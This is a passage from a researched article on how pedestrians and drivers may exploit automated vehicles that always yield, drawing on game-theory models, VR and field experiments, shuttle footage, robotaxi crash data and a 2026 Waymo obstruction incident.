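The predictions about adoption and about streets depend on different numbers of automated vehicles. Pedestrians could delay a recognisable robotaxi even if it were the only one in the city, so adoption could slow early. Children can play basketball in the road only when nearly every car is automated. Slower adoption could also delay this change in how streets are used, because if customers reject slow automated taxis, human drivers remain on the road and pedestrians still have reason to wait at the kerb.

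Millard-Ball does not treat any of this as inevitable. Planners could fence pedestrians off from the road or give them more space on it, and automated cars might instead encourage sprawl by making long commutes comfortable. The game supports the narrower claim that reliable braking shifts bargaining power towards pedestrians.

### Chicken with and without a threat

Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, describes Chicken as the usual model for conflicts in which the players are on a collision course. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both do far worse if neither swerves. For a pedestrian and a vehicle, let yielding cost D seconds and a crash cost C seconds. With D = 2 and C = 100, the possible results are:

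| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian yields** | Each loses 2 seconds | Pedestrian loses 2 seconds, vehicle none |
| **Pedestrian goes** | Vehicle loses 2 seconds, pedestrian none | Each loses 100 seconds |

Suppose the vehicle goes with probability g. A pedestrian who goes loses gC on average, and one who yields loses D. These losses are equal when g = D/C, or 2%. She would do better always to yield if the vehicle went more often than that, and always to go if it went less often. The same reasoning applies to the vehicle. When both sides go with probability D/C, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both then go in 0.02 × 0.02 of encounters, or 1 in 2,500.

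The result matches the earlier threshold, although C is measured from a different baseline. Here a crash is 100 seconds worse than crossing without delay, or 98 seconds worse than waiting. Substituting T = 2 and C = 98 into T/(T + C) also gives 2%.

If the vehicle always yields, only the left-hand column of results remains. The pedestrian loses two seconds if she yields and nothing if she goes, so she always goes. Any value she places on her time is enough to make her go, even if she is neither aggressive nor impatient.

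The vehicle now loses two seconds in every encounter. It lost the same amount on average when it could threaten to go, because going and yielding had the same expected loss at that equilibrium. In 96% of those encounters both sides yielded, and the game ended with each waiting for the other. On a real street they would have to decide again, so a model of whether a threat helps a vehicle make progress needs more than one turn.

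Chicken also has two other equilibria, in which one side always goes and the other always yields. Neither player can gain by departing from either one, and nobody crashes. A zebra crossing or a local custom can settle which side has priority, which the mathematics does not determine.

### Sequential Chicken

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and three co-authors, 2018) presents Sequential Chicken, a model of a vehicle and a pedestrian whose paths cross where no sign or signal gives either of them priority. The model divides their approach into many small decisions. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) compares it to a board game in which both players choose their moves in secret and then reveal them together.

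Each path is divided into squares, with the vehicle y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian x squares from it. On every turn, each player chooses SLOW, which moves them one square, or FAST, which moves them two. Both players want to arrive early, and each knows the other's penalties for delay and for a crash. They cannot steer aside or stop completely, and they can signal only through their choice of speed.

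In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) count a crash whenever both players are on square 0 or square 1. If only square 0 counted, a FAST player could jump over it and two players could pass through each other.

The value of a state, v(y, x), is the pair of results that the two players can expect if both play optimally from there. It is the equilibrium value of this one-turn game:

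| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Vehicle FAST** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

Every entry refers to a state nearer the crossing point, so a computer can start with the states in which somebody has crashed or passed, whose values are known, and work backwards.

Take the state in which both players are three squares away:

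- If both go FAST, each reaches square 1 and they crash.
- If both go SLOW, each reaches square 2. They have not crashed yet, but any move from there puts them on square 0 or 1, so they crash on the next turn.
- If one goes FAST and the other SLOW, they reach squares 1 and 2. Both can then go FAST, and the leader clears the crossing point just before the other arrives.

Equal speeds lead to a crash and different speeds avoid one, so each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Suppose that each player loses 100 seconds in a crash and one second by slowing when the other does not, and that the other player slows with probability p. A player who goes FAST then loses 100(1 − p) seconds on average, and one who goes SLOW loses 100p + (1 − p). These losses are equal when p = 99/199, so each player yields about 49.7% of the time. Because they cannot agree on who should yield, they crash about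 half the time, and each loses about 50 seconds on average.

The computer uses this loss to work out what players should do further from the crossing point. For example, if both players are five squares away and both go FAST, they reach the state just described, so the table for the game at five squares has a loss of about 50 seconds for that pair of moves. Players who foresee this have a reason to settle earlier who goes first.

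Far from the crossing point, each player is unlikely to yield on any particular turn. Soni and Fox explain that this probability rises towards one half as the players approach, and that by then one of them has almost certainly yielded. The danger at three squares is therefore large, but optimal players rarely get there. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal of intent, optimal play must leave some chance of a collision.

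A vehicle that might not yield regains bargaining power. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, argue that a small probability of not yielding makes a credible threat, which persuades some pedestrians to let the vehicle pass. For the woman with T = 10 and C = 1,000,000, the first formula shows that a probability of 1 in 50,000 is enough. Her average loss from collisions would be 20 seconds each time she stepped out, twice the time she would gain, so she would do better to wait.

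However, if a million people stepped out despite such a threat, because they had not heard of it, misjudged it or were children, the vehicle would hit about 20 of them. The model predicts the threat's effect but does not justify using it. Camara and Fox reject deliberate crashes as unethical and look for milder penalties. Soni and Fox have since tried the model on a real vehicle at very low speed.

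Some of the danger in Sequential Chicken arises because the model doesn't let players stop. Two players who are both two squares away crash only for this reason, whereas a real car moving slowly could brake. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) explain in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* that they left out complete stops because a stop could last forever and the mathematics requires games that end. This excludes a robotaxi's normal response to a person in its path. The model can show how a vehicle that keeps moving might bargain, but it does not prove that two careful road users must sometimes collide.

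### The freezing robot problem

A machine that gives way to everyone may make little or no progress. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem, a term they use for two different mechanisms.

The name goes back to *Unfreezing the robot*, a study of mobile robots in crowds by Trautman and Krause (2010). They observed that once a crowd becomes complex enough, existing planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours. This can happen without anyone exploiting the robot. The people around it may be willing to make room, but the software does not account for their cooperation.

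One cause is uncertainty. Like the Delft planner, such software keeps further away from people whose movements it cannot predict, and in a crowd the areas it avoids can cover all the available space. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument from earlier work that even perfect prediction of each individual's path would not solve the problem. If ten people are walking towards a robot in a corridor, a correct forecast of their present paths may leave no gap, because one appears only when the robot moves forward and people adjust.

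Later work on automated vehicles uses the name for what happens when pedestrians push in front of a vehicle because they have learned that it will always stop. Better prediction does not solve this version, because even a vehicle that predicted perfectly that a pedestrian would step out would still have to brake. A model of cooperation helps when people are willing to make room, but not when they have learned that they don't have to.

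How badly a vehicle freezes depends on how many people step out. Walking across one lane takes about 2.7 seconds, according to Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. Suppose that people step out independently at an average rate of λ per second, that each occupies the lane for τ seconds, and that the car waits until the lane is empty. Its average wait is then

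(e^(λτ) − λτ − 1)/λ.

With τ = 2.67 seconds, this gives:

| How often someone steps out | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Once every 10 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Once every 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Once a second | 11 seconds |
| Twice a second | 1 minute 41 seconds |

The wait is trivial on a quiet street but grows steeply on a busy one, where doubling the number of people from one to two a second makes it about nine times as long. Real waits would often be shorter, because people who cross in groups leave longer gaps. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, likewise consider game-theoretic models relevant only in crowded environments, though they add that these environments matter most for automated driving. A robotaxi that always yields could therefore keep almost the same average speed across a city but be unable to get through a few streets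 at lunchtime.

### Where the models depart from the street

No real vehicle stops every time. Software can fail, as it did in the Tempe crash, and even perfect software needs enough road to brake. A vehicle that "always yields" therefore yields only to people who step out early enough, and the pedestrian must judge what is early enough. If she gets it badly wrong 1 time in 10,000, her error alone exceeds the threshold of 1 in 100,000, however good the software is. A pedestrian who understood this would still exploit slow vehicles but would be wary of fast ones.

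**Recognising the vehicle.** Suppose that a share a of all cars is automated and that a pedestrian cannot tell which ones. With the failure rates used above, her average risk when she steps out is

(1 − a)/1,000 + a/1,000,000.

This falls below 1 in 100,000 only when more than 99% of cars are automated. Until then, the few remaining human drivers protect the automated cars from exploitation, as long as nobody can tell which cars are automated. A robotaxi with a distinctive body and sensors on its roof loses that protection.

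Michieli and Badia model a game between a cyclist and a car at a zebra crossing, with both automated and human-driven cars. The cyclist has priority only if she dismounts. She can recognise an automated car, and she always rides across in front of it because it always stops. In one equilibrium with a human driver, the driver refuses to stop in just under 3% of encounters, which is enough to make her yield in 94%. The exact percentages mean little because Michieli and Badia chose the payoffs themselves, but the result shows that a small risk of the driver not stopping can make a cyclist much more cautious.

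In their simulation, collisions become rarer as the share of automated vehicles grows. Researchers writing in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International warn that crashes could instead increase during the transition, because the two kinds of vehicle behave inconsistently with each other. Who is right may depend on whether people can tell the vehicles apart. If 90% of cars were automated and a pedestrian treated every car as automated, her risk each time she stepped out would be about 1 in 10,000, ten times the threshold. A lamp that marks automated driving would help her avoid this mistake, but it would also show her which cars she could safely force to yield.

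**Law and courtesy.** The simple models leave out penalties and manners. A fine worth f seconds that the pedestrian expects to pay with probability r lowers her threshold to

(T − rf)/(T + C).

If the fine equals an hour's pay and the police catch 1 offender in 1,000, rf is 3.6 seconds, and a threshold based on a gain of ten seconds falls by about a third. Michieli and Badia find a much stronger effect. In their model, a cyclist who loses priority and faces a fine yields even to a car that would have stopped for her. But they assume the fine is certain, which few pedestrians have reason to expect.

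Custom also determines who goes first. In the observational study by Lee and colleagues, most drivers slowed at a Munich zebra crossing, but none did at a site in the city where pedestrians had no priority, so a single probability of going cannot describe both places. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts Romans, who cross calmly through swirling traffic, with tourists, who hesitate and then dash. Both groups face the same drivers, but only the locals know what to expect of them. The equations also leave out courtesy, which can restrain people. Someone who would feel rude making a full taxi brake may wait even when q is practically zero.

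In a single game neither player has a reputation, but on a street the pedestrian has usually seen many cars before. One human driver's behavior tells her little about the next driver's, but vehicles in a fleet run much the same software, so seeing one stop is evidence about thousands of vehicles. News that the vehicles can be exploited can therefore spread faster than it would with human drivers, and a software update could make what people have learned out of date overnight.

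When crossings are repeated, each pedestrian who steps out saves herself a few seconds and delays passengers she will probably never meet. She may be a passenger herself on the way home, but waiting at the kerb in the morning won't make strangers wait for her in the evening. So although she benefits when traffic keeps moving, she has little reason to hold back unless a rule or a shared custom restrains others too.

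A pedestrian stands to lose far more in a collision than the people inside the vehicle, though a crash can be very costly for the operator, as Cruise found. Strangely, in the mixed equilibrium of simple Chicken, raising the pedestrian's loss from a crash makes the vehicle yield more often but doesn't change how often the pedestrian does. Each side goes just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going and yielding, so its probability of going depends on the other side's losses. Suppose the pedestrian loses 10,000 seconds in a crash and the vehicle loses 100, while each still loses two by yielding. The vehicle then goes in only 0.02% of encounters, while the pedestrian still goes in 2%.

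The literature on Sequential Chicken does not settle the matter. Camara and Fox report that the weaker side yields more often, while Soni and Fox report that the pedestrian's probability of yielding stays the same and the stronger vehicle yields less. In simple Chicken, the pedestrian's probability also stays the same, but the stronger vehicle yields more. This conflict doesn't prove either model wrong, because the sequential model has more turns and its own rule for choosing among equilibria. But it does mean that these models are not a reliable way to predict how a vehicle's greater strength affects who goes first.

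The threshold formula avoids this difficulty because it takes the vehicle's behaviour as given, so what the vehicle has at stake doesn't matter. The more a pedestrian fears a collision, the smaller the chance of the vehicle failing to yield that will keep her on the kerb. A frail person may keep waiting for robotaxis to pass long after a confident teenager has begun crossing in front of them, and the benefit of predictable stopping would then go mostly to the people who fear a collision least.

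## What experiments and street observations show

Game-theoretic models predict that people will step out in front of a vehicle once they trust it to stop, but the models' numbers depend on assumptions about how people value time and injury. Researchers have tested the prediction with questionnaires, virtual reality, cars with a hidden driver, a very slow experimental vehicle and cameras on public shuttles.

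Their results cover three behaviours, which news reports tend to lump together as "bullying":

- crossing more often because the vehicle is safe, usually to save time;
- testing the vehicle out of curiosity, for example by stepping into its path to see whether it brakes;
- obstructing it, by staying in its way or deliberately hindering it.

Someone who crosses early to catch a bus and someone who stands in front of a taxi for ten minutes both make a vehicle stop. But evidence that many people cross early doesn't show that anyone blocks vehicles for minutes at a time.

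### What people say they would do

One participant in a British study expected automated cars to stop and concluded that drivers would "mug them right off", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars*. Researchers have used larger surveys to find out whether other drivers think the same way.

*Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) describes a survey of 998 people, 495 in China and 503 in South Korea, who rated how likely they were to behave aggressively in eleven traffic situations. Half of the survey's versions described the other car as automated and half gave it a human driver. People reported a greater intention to "bully" the automated car, which Liu defines as improper or violent behaviour intended to damage or impede another vehicle. But one of the eleven items was overtaking a slow car on the right,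 which many drivers would do to avoid slowing down, so the survey is better evidence of impatience than of hostility. People's attitude to automated vehicles accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their intention to bully them (a correlation of −0.087).

Drivers may also feel less guilty about mistreating a machine. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video in which a car brakes hard in front of another. Viewers judged this less harshly when the car behind was automated, but only if the questions reminded them what kind of car it was.

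Other surveys found smaller differences or none. When Liu and a colleague asked about politeness in nine everyday situations, such as keeping a distance from the car ahead, people intended to treat automated and human-driven cars alike. Wong (2019), whom Liu cites as contrary evidence, found a difference in only one behaviour. People who thought they had the right of way were more likely to keep driving when they faced an automated car. In a video survey by Ma and Zhang, also in Liu's review, aggressive and moderate drivers intended to be more aggressive towards automated cars, while other drivers' intentions did not change.

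Pedestrians gave similar answers in *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022), which found a higher intention to cross in front of automated cars in some risky situations. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of automated truck platoons, reports that the 2022 study's participants, 493 people in Australia, saw less risk in crossing in front of automated cars and trusted them more. That fits the first behaviour on the list, crossing because the vehicle seems safe.

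A weakness of all these surveys is that nobody had to step off a kerb or cut in front of a car. Respondents also had to imagine how an automated vehicle drives, and many had probably never encountered one. Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, add that research has mostly described outward behaviour and neglected the psychology behind it.

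### Delivering pizza on a virtual street

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022). At the University of Oldenburg, 36 people with an average age of 25 wore virtual-reality headsets and crossed a simulated street to deliver pizzas. Cars came from the left at 50 km/h in two waves, about three seconds apart. Participants could wait for the second wave to pass or step into the gap and rely on the next car to stop.

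That next car was either automated or had a human driver. The automated car always braked for anyone who stepped out, and the researchers told participants so beforehand. A human driver might not stop. Participants could use a hand gesture and a button press to ask a driver to stop, and half the drivers agreed. A delivery earned one point, or two if it arrived on time, and in the urgent trials anyone who waited for the second wave was late.

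The researchers analysed the results twice. In the first analysis, participants facing a human driver had to decide without knowing whether the car would stop. The second analysis kept only decisions where the crash risk was about the same for both kinds of car, because the human driver had agreed to stop or would have agreed if asked.

| Condition | Crossed, human driver's response unknown | Crossed, equal crash risk |
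|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 26% | 72% |
| Automated car | 73% | 71% |
| No hurry | 35% | 66% |
| Time pressure | 49% | 78% |
| Alone at the kerb | 38% | 81% |
| Police officer present | 16% | 36% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% | 73% |
| Another pedestrian walks out | 74% | 100% |

People were almost three times as likely to cross in front of the automated car in the first analysis, but this difference disappeared in the second. Participants took advantage of the car's caution and apparently did not care that a computer was driving. This is close to what the threshold formula predicts, since the formula depends only on the chance that a vehicle fails to stop.

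The second analysis, which used 524 of the 860 observations, is less reliable than the first. Whether a trial with a human driver qualified depended partly on what the participant had done, so the analysis excluded people who dashed out without asking. Over all trials, including those in which a driver had agreed to stop, participants crossed in front of 71% of the automated cars and 57% of the human-driven ones. The gap thus narrowed to 14 percentage points when people could negotiate, even though half of the drivers refused.

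Time pressure made people bolder, but the presence of a police officer had a larger effect and made them more cautious, although the officer stopped only half of those who crossed in front of traffic, and those stopped simply earned no points for that delivery. The presence of a mother and child made no clear difference. The effect of the other pedestrian is hard to interpret because this character stopped the traffic, so participants who followed were crossing in front of vehicles that had already stopped for someone else.

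Şahin and colleagues wanted participants to act like pedestrians who have lived with automated cars for years, so they told them that the cars always yield. The experiment shows what people do once they are sure that a car will yield, but not whether they will become sure. The participants were also young, could not be hurt and rated the virtual street as not very realistic. Most said that on a real street they would generally follow the rules in front of children and police.

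### People without that assurance

When researchers do not promise that the car will stop, people tend to be more careful. *Wait or cross?* summarises a virtual-reality experiment in Versailles by Dommes and colleagues (2021), in which 30 younger and 30 older people crossed a two-way street with mixed traffic. They hesitated in front of automated cars, starting later and taking longer to cross. However, they accepted shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a conventional car approached in the far lane. This is worrying because the yielding car may draw people into the path of the other.

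A larger virtual-reality study, with 180 participants, also found that people waited longer when the traffic included automated vehicles. Şahin and colleagues, who review the study, attribute the difference from their own results to what participants knew about the cars. Some teenagers in the larger study discovered that the vehicles reacted to them and stepped back and forth on the road to play with them. These teenagers were testing the cars, but average waiting times alone would have shown only caution.

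An empty driver's seat does not seem to embolden people by itself. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants could cross in front of a virtual car travelling at 30 mph with an attentive driver, a driver looking down or nobody at the wheel. They crossed about equally often in all three cases, although questionnaires afterwards showed that they preferred having a driver. The researchers checked at the end that participants could see whether the seat was occupied. In a related test with a car that slowed down, 51% of crossings began before the car started to brake. Many pedestrians had therefore decided from its distance and speed, before any sign that it would yield.

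Few experiments follow people long enough to show learning. Şahin and colleagues mention one in which a steady stream of automated cars did not yield. After several had passed, participants crossed anyway to save time, relying on what they had heard about the cars' emergency braking. The experiment had no human-driven cars for comparison, so some participants might have lost patience with ordinary traffic too.

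### A real vehicle at 0.2 metres per second

Researchers have also tested Sequential Chicken, the game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle repeatedly choose between fast and slow. According to Soni and Fox, the tests began with two people playing a board game, then moved to people walking on a floor marked with squares. Later tests used virtual reality, where participants met large and small automated vehicles and could collide with them. The model fitted people's choices each time, but only if a collision was much less bad for them than it would be in real life.

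Soni and Fox then ran the game with a physical vehicle, OpenPodcar2, which carries one passenger. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of it. When the software predicted that the vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the same point at about the same time, it chose between full speed and half speed every half second, according to the model's best strategy. The software treated a collision as equivalent to a 100-second delay for each side.

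The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, less than half a mile an hour. To match it, the volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to between a third and a quarter of their normal pace. They knew that the vehicle might let them pass or try to go first, and that a person on board would abort the crossing if a volunteer was in danger. The volunteer would then count as "dead". The person on board held down a handle and could cut the motors by letting go. This safeguard was essential because the researchers had removed pedestrians from the data that the vehicle's ordinary obstacle avoidance used.

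The recordings contain 5,773 data points, of which 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle would have collided if both had kept their current speeds. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The contested data points are moments of decision, and several could come from the same crossing.

The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. This produced more close contests, as intended, but it also pushed the results towards an even split, so the 57% does not measure how often pedestrians beat automated vehicles. With a fixed starting point, the vehicle might have won far more or far less often.

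The researchers then found that a collision cost of 3 seconds, far less than 100, best explained the pedestrians' behaviour. In the simple version of Chicken, suppose a pedestrian loses one second by yielding. If the collision cost is 100 seconds, she should keep going only if the vehicle goes less than 1% of the time. If it is 3 seconds, she should keep going even if the vehicle goes almost one time in three.

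Nobody values a serious injury at three seconds, so the number must describe something else. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle too close, or that they trusted the operator on board to prevent a collision. The low speed supports both explanations. A vehicle moving at 0.2 m/s has about 1/4,500 of the energy it has at 30 mph, and a pedestrian can easily step away from it. Both the speed and the operator would make people bolder than on a street, so three seconds is probably far too low for ordinary traffic. The experiment did not vary the speed or the operator's presence, so it cannot separate their effects.

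The operator had to stop the vehicle three times in the 540 crossings. All three participants said afterwards that they had deliberately tested this human safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it. Because they were testing a person's reactions, their behaviour should not count as evidence that people test automated driving software. It does suggest that some people will test a safeguard once they know it exists. People could test a robotaxi's own braking for the same reason, though being wrong at 30 mph would be much more dangerous.

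Few contests were still undecided when the pedestrian came within the last metre of the vehicle. The model predicts that pedestrians at that distance yield about half the time, but in the data the share approached 100%, leaving aside the three emergency stops. Some participants also left the marked path, which the model doesn't allow.

The experiment shows that a vehicle can bargain with pedestrians under these conditions and that the model describes most of their choices reasonably well. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yields or one with a human driver, so it cannot show that unconditional yielding makes people push in, or that bargaining would stop them. The results also pool all 20 crossings, so they don't show whether people grew bolder with practice.

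### Staged driverless cars

Researchers can run a Wizard-of-Oz study on public roads by making a car look driverless while a hidden person drives it. This lets them test how people react to a car that appears to drive itself, without the risk of relying on unfinished software.

Pedestrians have mostly reacted normally to cars that appear to have no driver. In a 2016 study by Rothenbücher and colleagues, the driver wore a costume that looked like a car seat. Pedestrians who met the car reported seeing nobody at the wheel, but in most cases they managed the encounter smoothly as long as the car behaved predictably (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*).

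Other field studies recorded less friendly encounters. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) adopts the gaming term "griefing", which means harassing other players, for behaviour towards automated cars that ranged from curiosity to vandalism. Şahin and colleagues report that some people stepped in front of the cars on purpose. The behaviour included both testing and obstruction. These examples cannot show how common griefing is, because they don't include a count of the people who walked past and did nothing.

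Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment on drivers, separate from Soni and Fox's work. In Liu's summary, drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps when they thought the approaching car was automated than when it had a visible human driver. They also pulled in closer in front of the supposedly automated car after overtaking it. A person was driving the car in both cases, so the difference presumably came from what the other drivers believed about it. This is the best evidence outside a simulator that people take advantage of automation, although drivers have much less to fear from a collision than pedestrians do.

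### Shuttles in La Rochelle and Trikala

The most informative count from public streets, and one of the oldest, comes from the European project CityMobil2, which ran small automated shuttles in La Rochelle, France, in 2014 and 2015, and in Trikala, Greece, in 2015 and 2016. Madigan and colleagues analysed about 23 hours of video from cameras on one of the shuttles. They sorted 516 interactions into five types, counting as an interaction any moment when somebody entered the shuttle's path within about five metres of it, or changed course or stopped because of it.

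| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 | 61 |
| Passed alongside it | 85 | 140 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 |
| Stopped to let it go first | 22 | 15 |
| Tested it | 3 | 2 |

In 1% of the interactions, people tested the shuttle by stepping into its path or staying there until the last moment. They were seven times as likely to stop for the shuttle as to test it. At zebra crossings in Trikala, nine road users stopped to let the shuttle pass, even though pedestrians had priority there. The researchers would have expected three if the location made no difference.

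Five events are too few for a precise rate. If tests happen independently of each other, the count is compatible with anything from one test every two hours to one every fourteen. Even at the observed average of one in just under five hours, a shuttle running ten hours a day would be tested about twice a day, and its passengers might well notice.

The 186 people who crossed ahead of the shuttle are harder to classify. Some may have relied on it to stop, while others may have seen that it was slow and still some way off. The footage doesn't show why they crossed, and without footage of human-driven minibuses on the same route, nobody can tell whether 186 is high. The coding could also have missed obstruction, because the researchers left out rare situations that fitted none of the five types, including encounters with a shuttle already standing still.

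Soni and Fox cite this study as evidence that pedestrians quickly learn to push in front of a vehicle that always stops. The counts give that claim little support, because they don't follow individuals over time and they show people being cautious far more often than testing the vehicles. Merat and colleagues note that a trained operator rode in the shuttles, which may have made people behave more carefully.

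Later pilots in Norway were less reassuring. Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021), in *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, filmed shuttles in regular traffic and saw other road users overtake them dangerously or fail to give way. The shuttles also stopped abruptly and unexpectedly. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle that stops for no visible reason may overtake out of frustration rather than to exploit its caution.

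### Robotaxis in traffic

Robotaxis now drive at normal speeds through streets where residents see them every day, unlike the shuttles of a decade ago, which were slow novelties. If people learn to exploit automated vehicles, it should happen first on those streets.

The learning may be slower than the models predict, because robotaxis have not always yielded. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. One man's recordings at one crossing cannot establish a failure rate, and the software has changed since. But a pedestrian who had the same experience would have good reason to keep waiting at the kerb.

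*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) also points towards caution. It used a machine-learning model to simulate dangerous encounters and found that pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones. The researchers interpret this as vigilance towards an unfamiliar machine. The result depends on how accurately the model imitates real pedestrians, and people who have lived among robotaxis for years may no longer find them unfamiliar.

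A direct test would be to film the same streets and compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars travelling at similar speeds. The speeds have to match because human drivers also give way to jaywalkers, mostly when they are already driving well below the limit, according to Merat and colleagues. People would cross in front of a robotaxi in a traffic jam whatever they thought of its software.

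Such a study could be a manageable size. If 2% of pedestrians stepped out in front of human-driven cars and 4% in front of robotaxis, researchers would need roughly 1,100 encounters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The CityMobil2 footage captured about 22 interactions an hour, and at that rate researchers would need about 50 hours of video for each kind of vehicle.

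### Which behaviour the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for people taking advantage of a vehicle they believe is safe. The Oldenburg pedestrians did so when they knew the vehicle would stop, and drivers on a real road did so when they only thought the vehicle was automated. The hesitant participants in other experiments do not contradict this, because nobody had assured them that the cars would yield. It is still uncertain how many people on ordinary streets have this confidence, and how much of it they keep when a mistake could injure them.

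People also test automated vehicles out of curiosity, in virtual reality and on public roads, but the only count suggests this is rare. Curiosity may fade as the vehicles become familiar, but people will still want to save time, so a low rate of testing is weak evidence of how often they will cross for convenience.

These studies establish little about deliberate obstruction beyond the fact that it happens. Intentions rated on a ten-point scale are weak evidence that somebody would actually block a car, and the field reports don't give the total number of encounters, so they can't show how often obstruction occurs. The Oldenburg result doesn't help either, because a player crossing quickly to deliver a pizza has no reason to hold the car up for more than a moment.

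### Injuries and delay

None of these experiments shows how many injuries exploitation causes. The questionnaires and virtual streets involved no physical danger, and Soni and Fox's vehicle hit nobody. Crash statistics include injuries but not what led to them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American insurers' safety institute, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

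Exploitation has evidently not made these cars more dangerous overall than human drivers. It could still cause some of the remaining crashes, such as when a robotaxi brakes for somebody who steps out and the car behind fails to stop. The crash totals would also not include a pedestrian who crosses safely in front of a robotaxi, comes to expect the same from every car and is later hit by a human driver. The shorter gaps that people accepted in Versailles are some evidence for this risk.

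The experiments focus on the pedestrian's choice rather than the passenger's lost time, although delay should be easier to measure. Madigan and colleagues used software to calculate the shuttle's speed along its route, but a low speed could be due to a bend or a crowd as easily as to someone playing with the vehicle. An operator's logs could show how long its cars stand still with a person in front of them. Researchers would also need video to tell whether that person is a hurried commuter or someone teasing the car.

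## People who hold robotaxis in place on purpose

Someone who is angry at a robotaxi, or wants something from its passenger, may stand in front of it for minutes, and a car that waits for anyone in its way will stay stopped. Most public information about such obstruction comes from passengers, police and videos.

### Six minutes in San Francisco

One night in January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo with two other passengers. A man crossed the street in front of the car, turned back and screamed at them. Griffith reported in the New York Times that the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot.

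The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. Bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him. After about six minutes, he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. The police arrived soon after, and their report supported Fulop's account.

A different rule lay behind each stage. The purposes in the table are inferences from how the rules work.

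| Stage | Rule | Likely purpose | Effect that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man crosses in front and the car stops | The car yields to people in its path | To avoid hitting pedestrians | The man has a stationary car in front of him |
| He attacks the windows and doors, and the car stays | The car does not move while someone is close to it | To avoid running over or dragging a person | The attack itself keeps the car in place |
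| Support staff refuse to move the car | Staff do not direct it away while someone is nearby | To keep a distant worker from sending it into a person | The passengers' call does not free them |
| The passengers cannot drive away | Riders cannot take over the controls | To keep untrained or drunk riders from driving | They have to wait or get out |
| They stay inside | Waymo advises riders not to leave unless they urgently need to | To keep locked doors between them and the attacker | Their safety depends on the doors and windows |
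| The man steps away and the car leaves | The car continues once it has enough room | To end ordinary stops without delay | The attacker's movements determine when the attack ends |

All these rules are reasonable when the person beside the car is the one in danger. In January the passengers were in danger, but the software responded to the man's position without accounting for what he was doing. The support worker could have learned this from the passengers but followed the same distance rule, so having a human on the line added no judgement about whom the rule should protect.

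Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* quotes Koopman, the safety expert who analysed the Cruise crash, as calling a human driver "the captain of the ship", responsible for anything that can happen to it. He also doubts that call-centre workers could rescue passengers by driving the car remotely, because they would probably need too long to understand the situation. In January, however, the staff had several minutes, and Waymo's policy kept them from acting.

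There is a good reason for the policy. The Cruise crash showed what can happen when a car drives off with someone against it, and a man trying to lift a car may have his feet next to its wheels. Griffith writes that a taxi driver would have driven away. A human driver with a man directly in front of the bonnet would also risk killing him by driving off, but could wait for him to move aside, and would be held responsible for the decision. SFist asks whether the Waymo should have tried to get away even if it risked hitting him.

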